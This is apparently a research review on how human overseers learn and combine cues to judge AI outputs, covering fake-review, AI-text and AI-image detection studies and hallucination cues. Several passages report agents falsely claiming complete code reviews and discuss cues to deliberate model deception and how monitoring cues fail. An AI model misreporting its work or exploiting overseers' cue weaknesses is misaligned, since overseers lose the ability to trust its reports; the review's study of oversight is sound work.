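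These explanations were guesses, and Qu and colleagues tested them in two ways. First, they had four language models classify the Chicago reviews, and each did better with the descriptions than without them, by 2 to 4.5 percentage points. Second, they trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The classifier that used words was right 74% of the time and the one that used descriptions 72%. A classifier that used both was right 78% of the time, so the descriptions added information that the words missed. The classifier that used only descriptions caught 86% of the fakes, compared with 60% for the one that used only words, but a third of the reviews it flagged were genuine.

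One of the four models, Haiku 4.5, also wrote a list of descriptions from its general knowledge, without seeing any predictive words. It was right 60% of the time with that list and 67% of the time with no list. An organisation that asks experienced staff to list the signs of a bad output, without checking that those signs predict bad outputs, may also end up with a plausible list that makes judgements less accurate.

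Eight people then judged reviews with the highlighted words alone and with the descriptions added. All eight found the words alone confusing and tended to invent their own reasons for the highlighting. The descriptions made more sense to them, but seven accepted only those that matched their existing ideas about fake reviews. The sample was tiny, and a larger experiment by the same group did find that descriptions helped people more than highlighted words. Still, people seem least inclined to follow a cue list where it contradicts their beliefs, which is where it is most valuable.

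### Where the known answers come from

If it takes an expert a day to check one output, few outputs will have reliable labels, and those that do may not be typical. Labels that take less work introduce their own errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines automatic methods for spotting false answers to factual questions. Researchers often score such methods with labels from ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The paper compares these labels with ones from a language model, based on whether the answer's meaning was right. The language model's labels agreed far more closely with those of human annotators.

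The measure there is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. One method had an AUC of 0.85 with the word-overlap labels and 0.58 with the better ones. Word overlap also gives long answers lower scores because of their length, so with those labels length would look like a valid cue even if long answers were just as accurate as short ones.

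Another way to get ground truth is to plant the errors, as Tosato did with defects in files. Planting can produce any number of labelled cases, but only of flaws that somebody thought of. A person breaking one line of a working program leaves different traces from a model solving the wrong problem, so the cue list may end up describing how people plant bugs rather than how models fail. The hotel reviews have the same weakness, because a crowd worker who invents a stay may write differently from a hotel owner praising their own hotel.

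Planted sets also tend to contain far too many flaws, which distorts the cue validities that overseers would be told. In the earlier invented example, half the answers were wrong. Suppose bad citations still appear in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, but only 5% of answers are wrong. Then only 17% of the answers with a bad citation are wrong, and the cue's validity falls from 0.60 to about 0.31. A team that measures validities on a half-flawed set has to recalculate them for the error rate its overseers will encounter.

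Experts can label real errors instead. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge a system's answers about papers they had written themselves. The team identified 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers, then tried the scheme with ten more scientists. They illustrate what expertise adds with an answer about how a microphone array was tested. The developer noted missing detail, while the scientist saw that the answer put the tests in the wrong order.

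Experts also miss errors when they label answers. The ten scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers, but the scheme seemed to help them find errors they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and bad citations. Without it, they would presumably have labeled some flawed answers as sound, and cues that predict those errors would have seemed useless. The sets are also small, and most of the 20 patterns are kinds of error rather than cues. For example, an overseer who doesn't know the field can't recognize an "invented technical term".

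### The cues people use

The classic demonstration that people use the wrong cues to identify AI text comes from just before ChatGPT's release. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or a language model had written profiles from job, dating and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither money for correct answers nor immediate feedback on each verdict improved their accuracy.

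Participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they were not guessing at random. The researchers therefore measured both halves of the lens model by using the same profile features to predict who participants thought had written the text and who actually had.

| Feature of the profile | How it swayed people | How it related to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Odds of "AI" up 10.5% | Odds of AI up 23% |
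| Repetitive content | Odds of "AI" up 8% | Odds of AI up 47% |
| Grammatical problems | Odds of "AI" up 5% | Odds of AI down 15% |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Towards "AI" | More common in human text |
| First-person speech, family topics | Towards "human" | No clear relation |

Separate raters had marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive. A rule that called a profile AI-written if at least a third of its raters marked it this way was right 58.8% of the time. So people could see useful cues, but they gave too much weight to cues that were useless or that they read backward. Better weighting would have helped only a limited amount, since 58.8% is still a poor score. Jakesch and colleagues also used people's habits to select AI text that was judged human more often than real human text was.

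*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) finds that these users detect AI text accurately, doing much better than participants in earlier studies. They mentioned vocabulary most often as a cue, and they took flawless grammar as a sign of AI, whereas many of Jakesch's participants did the reverse. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) reports that people judging health advice still took emotion as a sign of a human writer, and that such cues misled them about AI-written advice on diabetes.

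Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the answers of 1,667 adults who had each sorted 20 portraits into photographs and AI images. They were right 85% of the time. Afterwards they ticked the cues they had used on a list that included nine visual cues. Only skin texture was associated with better performance, by 3.8 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex and device. The 43% who said they had looked at the eyes tended to do worse, as did those who had looked for abnormal text. Eyes may still be informative, because people who were already struggling may have turned to the eyes for help.

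Asking good judges which cues they use can fail to reveal which cues are valid, though it would be much easier than measuring validity. Kim and colleagues had 19 AI models judge the same portraits and give a one-sentence reason each time. When the models mentioned overly smooth skin, their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI images and 78 points lower on real photographs. Models that answered "AI" tended to call the skin too smooth whether or not they were right.

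Two other large catalogues of cues are good sources of candidates for testing, but they also don't report validities, or how well each cue predicts the truth. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) lists 251 features from models' explanations of 9,728 authorship judgments, and presents them as cues the models cited, not as reliable markers. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), 74% of Reddit comments that mention audio conclude that a clip is AI-made, compared with 53% of all comments. These figures show how the cue relates to commenters' verdicts, not to whether the clips were actually AI-made.

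This research concerns who made something, not whether it is any good. An overseer of AI usually already knows that an AI system wrote the output. In that case, even a perfect sign of AI authorship would have no validity for the overseer's decision, because it would appear in sound and flawed outputs alike. The method still applies to overseeing AI, as does the warning that people can confidently believe the opposite of what a cue indicates.

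### Cues to wrong answers

Citations are the obvious place to look for factual errors, but what the overseer checks matters. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents answering biomedical research questions. Only about 0.7% had an invented identifier, while 15.9% of the real identifiers pointed to the wrong paper. An overseer who only confirmed that each reference existed would have caught almost none of the bad citations. Checking that references exist is far more useful in research mathematics, where the paper cites a fake-reference rate of about 54%.

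*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that don't support the claim. It describes an earlier report-writing system whose remaining citation errors came mostly from loose paraphrase and from connections that the sources did not make. Someone has to read the source to catch those errors. A bad citation is a flaw in itself, but measuring how well it predicts a wrong answer also requires scoring the answers for correctness.

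Disagreement between repeated answers is a cue that overseers can check without expertise, by asking the same question several times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question and checked whether they all meant the same thing as the original. When wrong answers varied between attempts, a measure of disagreement separated them from right answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, at best barely better than guessing and often worse.

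Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many of the consistent ones, or slightly more. So the cue gets weaker as models improve, even if the overseer's procedure stays the same and nobody tries to defeat it, because consistent errors make up a larger share of the total. For example, if the cue's AUC is 0.90 for errors that vary and 0.45 for consistent ones, its overall AUC is 0.81 when one error in five is consistent and 0.63 when three in five are.

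Asking a different model the same question may help. Of the questions that one model consistently got wrong, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This figure comes from one pair of fairly old models, so it may not hold for today's.

Length is a more useful cue than its reputation suggests, at least for some tasks. In *HalluCXR* (2026), AI models described chest X-rays, and the length of the answer alone predicted false content with an AUC of 0.78. Of the longest fifth of answers, 97% contained something false. This may be partly because longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. If each statement has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five statements has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with thirty has a 60% chance. In that case, an overseer can infer that a long answer probably contains an error, but has no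 more reason to doubt any particular statement in it.

For targeted questions, whose answers were all short, length was useless as a cue (AUC 0.45). The relation was also not linear, since the shortest answers were worse than the next-shortest group. Raters in PRISM tended to score answers partly by length. If raters find long answers reassuring when long answers are more likely to contain an error, length will mislead them even though it could help them spot errors.

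Length also affects how well people read an answer. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that when an AI answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer between about 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the length of the AI answer. Across all AI answers, right and wrong, they did best with medium-length ones. An overseer can therefore judge a long answer less accurately even without using length as a cue.

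Confidence is harder to assess as a cue because it varies so much between models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared several models with people who answered 66% of questions correctly and believed they had answered 70%. Models of similar accuracy were much more overconfident. Among the 19 models in the portrait study, those from June 2026 mostly reported about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, but some released four weeks later were up to 12 points more confident when right. An overseer who had learned in June to ignore stated confidence would have been ignoring a modestly useful cue by the end of July. The researchers asked for these confidence ratings, and how confident an ordinary answer sounds may relate to accuracy differently.

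Reasoning errors are a problem because the explanation that should expose them also persuades people to accept the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In another experiment, people who saw an explanation on its own trusted it as much when it misrepresented the model's reasoning as when it was genuine. Wrong answers can even be more convincing than correct ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither sources nor explanations agreed with 78% of the incorrect answers and 67% of the correct ones. This is a worst case, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

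For code and other agent work, the better cues may lie outside the finished product. In Tosato's experiment, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed more defects, and the transcript of their actions showed that the claim was false. A person can look for a mismatch between report and transcript without first finding the defect. How well this would work for errors that were not deliberately planted has not yet been measured.

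There is very little evidence on cues to deliberate deception by a model, too little to justify giving overseers a list of them. To measure such cues, researchers need outputs reliably labelled "deceptive", so they must know what the model was doing as well as what it wrote. Epoch's reviewers had full transcripts of two misleading write-ups and still could not decide between cheating, confusion and incoherence. Researchers could instruct a model to deceive and label those outputs, but the flaws would again be planted, and a model that misleads without instruction may write differently. The fake hotel reviews don't provide the missing evidence, because people wrote them.

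### Validities that change with the text and the model

A cue's validity applies only to the outputs on which it was measured. The clearest evidence comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), in which language models, not people, judged whether German texts were written by people or AI. The texts were newspaper articles, textbook summaries and chat messages cut to 25 words.

In one experiment, Laubrock further trained a small open model on about 2,000 judgments of news articles, with the correct answers. Other copies of the model were trained on the same articles with random labels. The table shows each version's sensitivity as d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a judge ranks the texts backwards.

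| Texts judged | Trained with correct news labels | Trained with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training articles | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The training worked extremely well on news and carried over to textbooks, though other AI systems had written those texts. On chat messages, it made the model perform worse than guessing. The model had learned what distinguishes AI news from human news, and many of those differences are reversed in chats.

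Laubrock found the same reversal without using a language model as a judge. Simple word-counting classifiers trained on the news articles also ranked the chats backwards, at about −0.5. So the cues themselves had changed direction, and a person who learned them from news would have the same problem. Formality also varied by type of text, with AI texts less formal than human ones in the chats and newspaper articles but more formal in the textbook summaries. People might cope better than the models, since human participants in a separate experiment ranked the chat messages in the right direction, with an AUC of 0.82.

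The chats contained enough valid cues for a word-counting classifier trained on other chats to separate them well, with a d′ of 1.73. The models used the available cues badly. Laubrock calculated the lens model's matching index from 34 text properties, and it was around −0.5 or −0.6 for most of the models with the usual assistant training. Those models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection had fewer of them.

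Time has a similar effect. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from three generations write texts and judge one another's, again with no human participants. Averaged over all the judges, accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 (2024) and 73% on those by Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). The judges sometimes mistook AI text for human because it contained specific detail, which they tend to associate with human writers. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still right 99% of the time on average. Newer text seems to lack the cues that weak judges rely on, but still has some that a strong judge can use.

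People's beliefs about what marks AI text also change quickly. In early 2025, the frequent ChatGPT users said that AI text avoided dashes, but by 2026 Laubrock's students in Germany listed dashes as a sign of AI writing. These are impressions in two languages, not measurements of how well dashes predict AI text, and dashes were barely informative in the short chats. Still, a training course that taught either rule would have been out of date, or wrong for its readers, within about a year.

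All of these changes happened without anybody altering the outputs to win a judge's approval, which can also make cues fail. Reports of a cue's validity should therefore state the model, the type of output and the date, and the validity should be measured again when any of these changes. Checking a hundred more outputs gives a correlation to within about ±0.2, which is precise enough to show that a strong cue has stopped working or reversed, but not to track small shifts. If each output takes a day to check, even a hundred is a lot of work for every new model.

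### When a trust cue is warranted

A cue can predict quality and still mislead the person who reads it. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, propose a test for the cues that a system's makers choose to display, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation or a certificate. They call a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as it deserves. The paper is conceptual and concerns trust in a system as a whole, but the conditions also apply fairly well to single outputs.

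Liao and Sundar's relevance condition is close to cue validity, and their calibration condition, which concerns users' trust, adds cue use. To check calibration, a researcher can vary the quality of the system and see whether people's trust changes with it. Liao and Sundar accept that this often requires too many resources. When it does, they ask whether users are able and motivated to examine the cue properly or, if not, whether the cue avoids triggering an unfounded rule of thumb. An accurate explanation can still fail this test, because many people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

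For truthfulness, they borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, that signals stay honest if faking them takes too many resources. They suggest that makers favour "expensive" cues, such as outside audits and certification, but note that the expense may shut out smaller companies. The same idea works fairly well for sorting the cues in AI outputs. A language model can very easily make an output long, polished and confident in tone. An agent with a search tool can easily find a reference that exists, but finding a passage that supports the claim is harder if the claim is false. An agent can also easily say that it read every file, but the surrounding software can automatically log which files it opened.

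## Teaching the cues: rules, examples and right-or-wrong feedback

A team that knows which cues predict flawed outputs still has to teach its overseers to use them. It can write the cues down as rules, or show overseers labelled outputs with the cues marked. It can also leave the cues unstated, have overseers judge outputs it already knows to be flawed or sound, and tell them after each judgment whether they were right.

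In the lens model equation, a written list should mainly raise matching (G), because overseers learn from it what to rely on and what to ignore. It helps less if they can't recognise the cue. An overseer who has read that bad citations predict errors may still miss half of them, and these misses look like inconsistency, which lowers Rs. Marked examples show what the cue looks like and should raise both G and Rs. With outcome feedback, overseers have to work out the weights themselves, which was slow in the laboratory and often made people less consistent. But they may also learn something that isn't on any list, which would raise C. None of these methods changes predictability (Re).

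Most training experiments report only the percentage of correct verdicts, so readers have to infer which part of the equation moved.

### Rules and marked examples for fake reviews

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) compared rules with marked examples to find out whether people could learn what a simple classifier had learned about fake reviews. They used the Chicago hotel reviews described earlier, half of them fake. The classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, was right about 86% of the time on reviews it had not seen. BERT, a language model of that period, was right 91% of the time.

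Their first experiment divided 480 crowd workers into six groups. One group spent at least 30 seconds reading six rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones contain more about where things are in the hotel. Three groups worked through ten example reviews. They guessed whether each was fake, then saw the true answer, the classifier's verdict and the ten words that most influenced it, in red if they pointed to a fake and in green if they pointed to a genuine review. These three groups differed only in how the researchers picked the examples: at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat important words at intervals. A fifth group got both rules and examples, and the sixth got no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

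The trained groups were right about 60% of the time. Only the rules and the random examples led to significantly better accuracy than no training, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would work better than rules and that carefully chosen examples would work better than random ones, but they found neither effect. About 90% of participants who got both rules and examples called the training helpful, compared with 74% of all trained participants, but they were no more accurate than the others.

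In the second experiment, all 480 participants took the combined tutorial, and most also received help while judging the test reviews. Accuracy rose above 70% when the important words appeared in red and green. When the same words were all in blue, accuracy didn't improve significantly, so people needed to know which answer each cue pointed to, as in the yes-or-no laboratory tasks. Adding the classifier's verdict, the rules and a statement that the classifier was 86% accurate didn't significantly increase accuracy any further.

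This jump may mean that people had understood the tutorial but could not find and remember the cues on their own. It may also be that the colours nearly reveal the classifier's verdict, since a participant can compare the amounts of red and green without understanding anything. Even with the colours, people still performed well below the classifier. Of the 320 participants who had them, 26 did better than the classifier on the reviews they judged, compared with 2 of the 480 in the first experiment.

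The third experiment compared words from the simple classifier with words from BERT, with and without a tutorial. Tutorials helped in every case. People did better with the simple classifier's words, although BERT was more accurate. So the cues that best predict the truth are not necessarily the best ones to teach, because people may be unable to weight them correctly.

### Why "Chicago" is hard to use

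Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering students to think aloud while they learned and judged. All 12 who had seen marked examples were confused about why particular words were marked. Seven of them resorted to memorising words, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Others made up their own theories, and one decided that nobody would bother to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

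The word "Chicago" predicts a fake review in this collection because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. But genuine reviews name the city too, and someone who knows only the word can't tell which mentions matter. Knowing the reason lets them look for missing detail, even in a review without the word "Chicago", and recognize where the cue stops working. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be a specific comparison, which would suggest a real traveller.

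Suppose a team overseeing AI agents finds that reports containing the word "comprehensive" are more likely to come from agents that skipped files. An overseer who learns only the word will distrust some honest reports and miss dishonest ones that say "thorough" instead. If the team explains that an agent that skipped files praises its coverage in general terms because it can't describe what it never opened, the overseer can check whether the report says anything specific about each file.

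Lai and colleagues did not test whether such reasons help. Their rules, which were broader than single words but came without explanations, did no better than the marked examples. Qu's group later provided better evidence, finding that descriptions of writing habits helped people more than highlighted words did.

### Instructions and examples for machine-written text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried similar methods on text from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Crowd workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or the model had written them. Without training, they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Nearly half of the reasons they gave concerned the form of the text, such as spelling, grammar or style, and different people cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

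Another 1,170 people received one of three short trainings: instructions, examples or paired comparison. The instructions group read that they should look for repetition and factual mistakes, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. The examples group saw three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation of the clues. The paired comparison group saw the same three texts, each beside a text from the other source that began with the same prompt, and had to say which one the machine had written. The table averages the results over the three types of text.

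| Training | Correct | Texts judged human | "Definitely" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Paired comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the examples significantly affected accuracy, and the effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. When people saw the examples, the share of the reasons they gave for their verdicts that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%, so they had taken in the advice about where to look. They also became much surer of their verdicts, although their accuracy rose by only five points.

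This is a fairly weak test of cue teaching. Clark and colleagues chose the cues from earlier research and from participants' comments in a pilot study, but did not measure how well the cues predicted authorship in these texts. If the cues predicted it poorly, even a perfectly trained judge would have done badly, and the results can't distinguish that from a failure to learn. Three practice texts are also very few to learn from. Clark and colleagues still recommend examples to anyone running such evaluations, partly because examples correct people's expectations of how well machines write.

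### When right answers alone were enough

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave participants no list of cues and no explanations. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to administrative prose. They paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words of what the human author had written next. For each of 17 such pairs, 254 native Czech speakers said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were. In the feedback condition, participants learned after each pair whether they were right. The others saw their results only at the end.

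People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and those without it 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with every pair, while without it they did not change significantly. The two groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at the highest confidence rating, a problem that feedback largely removed.

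Some of the improvement came from giving up false beliefs. Participants found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Those without feedback also expected AI text to be stiff and formal, which helped them when the AI text fit that description but misled them otherwise. With feedback, people relied much less on style and somewhat less on readability. In lens model terms, this would be a gain in matching.

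The belief that human text is easier to read weakened but did not disappear. A participant who called the less readable text human every time would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the average person with feedback. One sentence of cue-validity feedback, such as "the text you find easier to read is usually the AI's", might have taught participants as much as being told the right answer seventeen times. Milička and colleagues did not test this, and people may have trouble following a rule that contradicts their intuition.

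Outcome feedback worked poorly in most of the laboratory studies, and there are several plausible reasons why it worked better here. The answers contained no added noise, unlike those in the standard laboratory task. Each Czech text had one author, so an error more often meant that the reader had missed something. Single cues were still unreliable, and judging by readability alone would have given the wrong answer in about three pairs out of ten. But a text contains far more cues than a laboratory card, and a reader can reread it to find another.

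Showing the texts in pairs probably helped too. Both texts continued the same passage, so they were similar in topic and style, and they stayed on the screen with their true labels after the participant had answered. That makes it easier to see which features distinguish the machine's text. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, participants judged one profile at a time, and immediate feedback didn't improve their accuracy. The two studies also differed in language, model and type of text, so this comparison is only suggestive. Clark's paired training had little effect, but it consisted of only three pairs, and participants then judged single texts.

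Finally, the participants started with beliefs that were easy to correct. Someone who assumes that a human wrote the smoother text will be wrong in most pairs and will find out within a few minutes. A belief that is wrong only slightly more often than it is right would take much longer to correct.

An organisation could create some of these conditions for its overseers, for example by pairing a flawed answer with a corrected version and labelling both after the overseer has chosen between them. It would need reliable labels, and overseers would still have to apply what they learned to ordinary work, where they see one answer at a time.

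### Training people to spot AI-made images

Researchers have studied training with images much more than with text, probably because visual faults such as an extra finger are easy to point out. A written list of cues seems to be the weakest training method for images. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Bray and colleagues gave people advice about faults in AI-made faces, either once or with reminders, and found no significant improvement over no training.

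Gray and colleagues instead pointed out the faults, in training that took about five minutes. Participants saw six fake faces with a fault marked in each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and looked at the six examples again. Ordinary participants who had this training caught 51% of fake faces, while a separate untrained group caught 31%. Among super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, the trained group caught 64% and the untrained group 41%.

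Training brought ordinary people only up to about chance. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.49 without training, meaning they judged fake faces to be real more often than they did real faces, and −0.07 with it. The training seems to have removed a misleading impression without giving them a cue that worked. Super-recognisers scored 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it. Both groups improved by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' advantage comes from something other than spotting the faults taught in training. The training combined marked examples with outcome feedback, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the improvement.

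Professionals can also improve. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a half-hour lesson from an expert. The lesson included 50 AI images and 7 real ones and covered five kinds of fault, including impossible anatomy, waxy textures and shadows that break the laws of physics. The analysts also learned that real photographs can contain odd artefacts, and that they should not rely too heavily on any single cue.

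Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on real images. Their published coefficients suggest a smaller gain. Some analysts judged image set A before the training and set B after it, and the others did the reverse. The 9 points come from the interaction between set order and phase (before or after training), which in this design reflects how much harder one set was than the other. If training helps equally on both sets, its effect cancels out of that term.

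Comparing the same pictures with and without training avoids this problem. By the same coefficients, accuracy on set A was 72% among untrained analysts and 78% among trained ones, and on set B it was 68% and 73%. The gain is five or six points overall, about eight on AI images and three on real ones. A separate calculation that averages over both orders shows d′ rising by 0.36, so the analysts did become better at telling the two apart. But the gains by image type contradict the paper's most encouraging claim, that the training mainly helped analysts recognise real photographs.

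### Cue instruction against outcome feedback

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) came close to making the comparison that matters most for overseers. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, they assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons.

| Lesson | What participants received |
|---|---|
| Text | Five written hints about common faults in AI images |
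| Pictures | The same hints, each with an AI image and a note on its fault |
| Game | The same hints and images, with points for clicking on the fault within 30 seconds |
| Feedback | Five AI images and five real ones to judge, with only "correct" or "incorrect" after each |
| Background | A short explanation of how image generators work |

The feedback group saw AI images similar to those in the picture and game lessons but got no description of the faults. This allows a fairly clean comparison between learning the cues and learning the answers. Afterwards, everyone sorted 10 AI images and 5 real ones.

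The lessons improved people's detection of AI images by up to 13 percentage points without making them worse at recognising real ones. In their review of the experiment, Kamali and colleagues report that pointing out the typical faults worked best. This agrees with the laboratory result that people learn more from information about cues than from being told the right answers.

Ten images may have been too few for feedback to help, however. In the Czech experiment, people with feedback were consistently ahead only in the second half of their 17 pairs. The hints also differed from full cue-validity feedback. They described fake images as "often" having anatomical errors, for example, but gave no figures for how often such errors appear in fake and in real images.

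More importantly, Geissler's participants judged where an image came from, not whether an answer, program or report was sound. A direct test would use AI outputs of known correctness, give one group of overseers the measured validity of each cue and another the right answers, and then test both on new outputs without help. None of the experiments described here did that, and none used code.

Even simple studies that train people on hallucinated answers, in which a language model has made something up, are hard to find and may not exist yet. Researchers have instead tested help that people receive while they read. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions using a system that hallucinated to varying degrees. When it hallucinated a lot, participants were right 81% of the time with warnings tailored to the output, 69% with a standard warning and 56% with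 no warning. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results shown with the answers helped people detect hallucinations.

Such help may well be more useful to an organisation than training, because overseers don't have to remember anything. But they then depend on something else to produce a good warning or find the right page for every output. We can't tell from these results whether people would recognise a hallucination once the help was gone.

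### How long the gains last and whether they reach new models

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of teaching them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested people five months later, and also compared a general lesson with one tailored to a particular image generator.

The researchers first catalogued the visible faults in 500 fake faces from five generators. The generators had quite different faults. In more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with glasses, the left and right sides of the glasses didn't match. The researchers found no mismatched glasses in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, but images from those two generators more often looked too perfect.

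Guo and colleagues then assigned 524 people to one generator each. Some took a general lesson on all five generators, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others took a lesson on the faults of their assigned generator, with a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. Both lessons explained the right answer to each question. The table shows how often people correctly judged single images before and after the lesson.

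| Generator (year) | General lesson | Generator's own lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

The difference between the two lessons' gains was statistically significant for the two newer generators but not for the three older ones. The general lesson did not help people judge GPT-5 images, and it made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion images because they began to reject real photographs. The study had no untrained group and used different images before and after the lesson, so the contrast between the lessons is more reliable than the size of either gain.

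The harm from the general lesson fits the laboratory finding that irrelevant cues lower performance. Someone who has learned to look for mismatched glasses, odd teeth and strange backgrounds can find something suspicious in many real photographs. If the generator no longer makes those mistakes, looking for them produces only false alarms. A long list of every AI system's known faults could also lead overseers of text or code to raise false alarms.

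After five months, 342 participants returned and took the same test again. Guo and colleagues compared 20 combinations of lesson, generator and test format, and found no significant decline in any of them. The largest drop was from 76% to 69%, among people who had taken the general lesson and compared StyleGAN2 faces with real ones side by side. Returning participants did about as well on 20 new images. This is the best evidence so far that people remember cues for months, but each group had only about 34 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. People who had found the lesson useful may also have been more willing to come back.

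Remembering a cue helps only as long as the cue remains valid. Guo and colleagues did not directly test whether the skill carries over to a new model, which would mean training people on some generators and testing them on another. In Geissler's experiment, most of the teaching images came from DALL-E 3, while the test also included images from Midjourney and fakes that had gone viral, so some of the gain probably carried over between generators of the same period. But the general lesson covered GPT-5's faults as well as other generators' and still didn't help people judge GPT-5's images. A lesson that left out GPT-5's faults seems unlikely to have done better.

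An organisation that oversees AI would therefore probably have to revise its lessons whenever it adopts a new model. The revised lessons need not take overseers long, since the tailored lessons were shorter than the general one and worked at least as well.

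## Combining the cues: one, several or a formula

An overseer who knows which cues are valid still has to combine them into a verdict. The overseer must find every cue in the output, decide how much weight to give each one, and do both consistently across outputs. An extra cue adds information, but the overseer may also overlook it or weigh it badly.

Suppose an overseer has three uncorrelated cues to wrong answers, with validities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.26. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.) With the best weights, the cues together predict the truth at Re = 0.60. An overseer who uses only the strongest cue has no weights to get wrong, so matching is perfect (G = 1). If that cue is easy enough to check that the overseer's consistency (Rs) is 0.90, accuracy is 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41. Now suppose the overseer uses all three cues, but relies too heavily on a weaker one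 (G = 0.80) and is less consistent (Rs = 0.70). Accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.34, which is lower than with the strongest cue alone, even though the two added cues are valid.

This overseer would need a G·Rs above about 0.68 to do better with three cues than with one. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, people averaged 0.72 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.58 in tasks with more, so three cues could be better or worse than one.

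### What more cues do to a judge

Having more cues mainly makes it harder to weight them correctly. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Consistency did not depend on the number of cues, so the drop in consistency in the invented example is less typical than the drop in matching. Accuracy averaged 0.63 with two cues, 0.55 with three and 0.51 with more, though the last two figures do not differ significantly.

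Overlap between cues may explain some of this. Cues were unrelated in 80% of the three-cue tasks but in only 15% of the tasks with more than three. People matched the best weights less closely when cues overlapped, even after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues.

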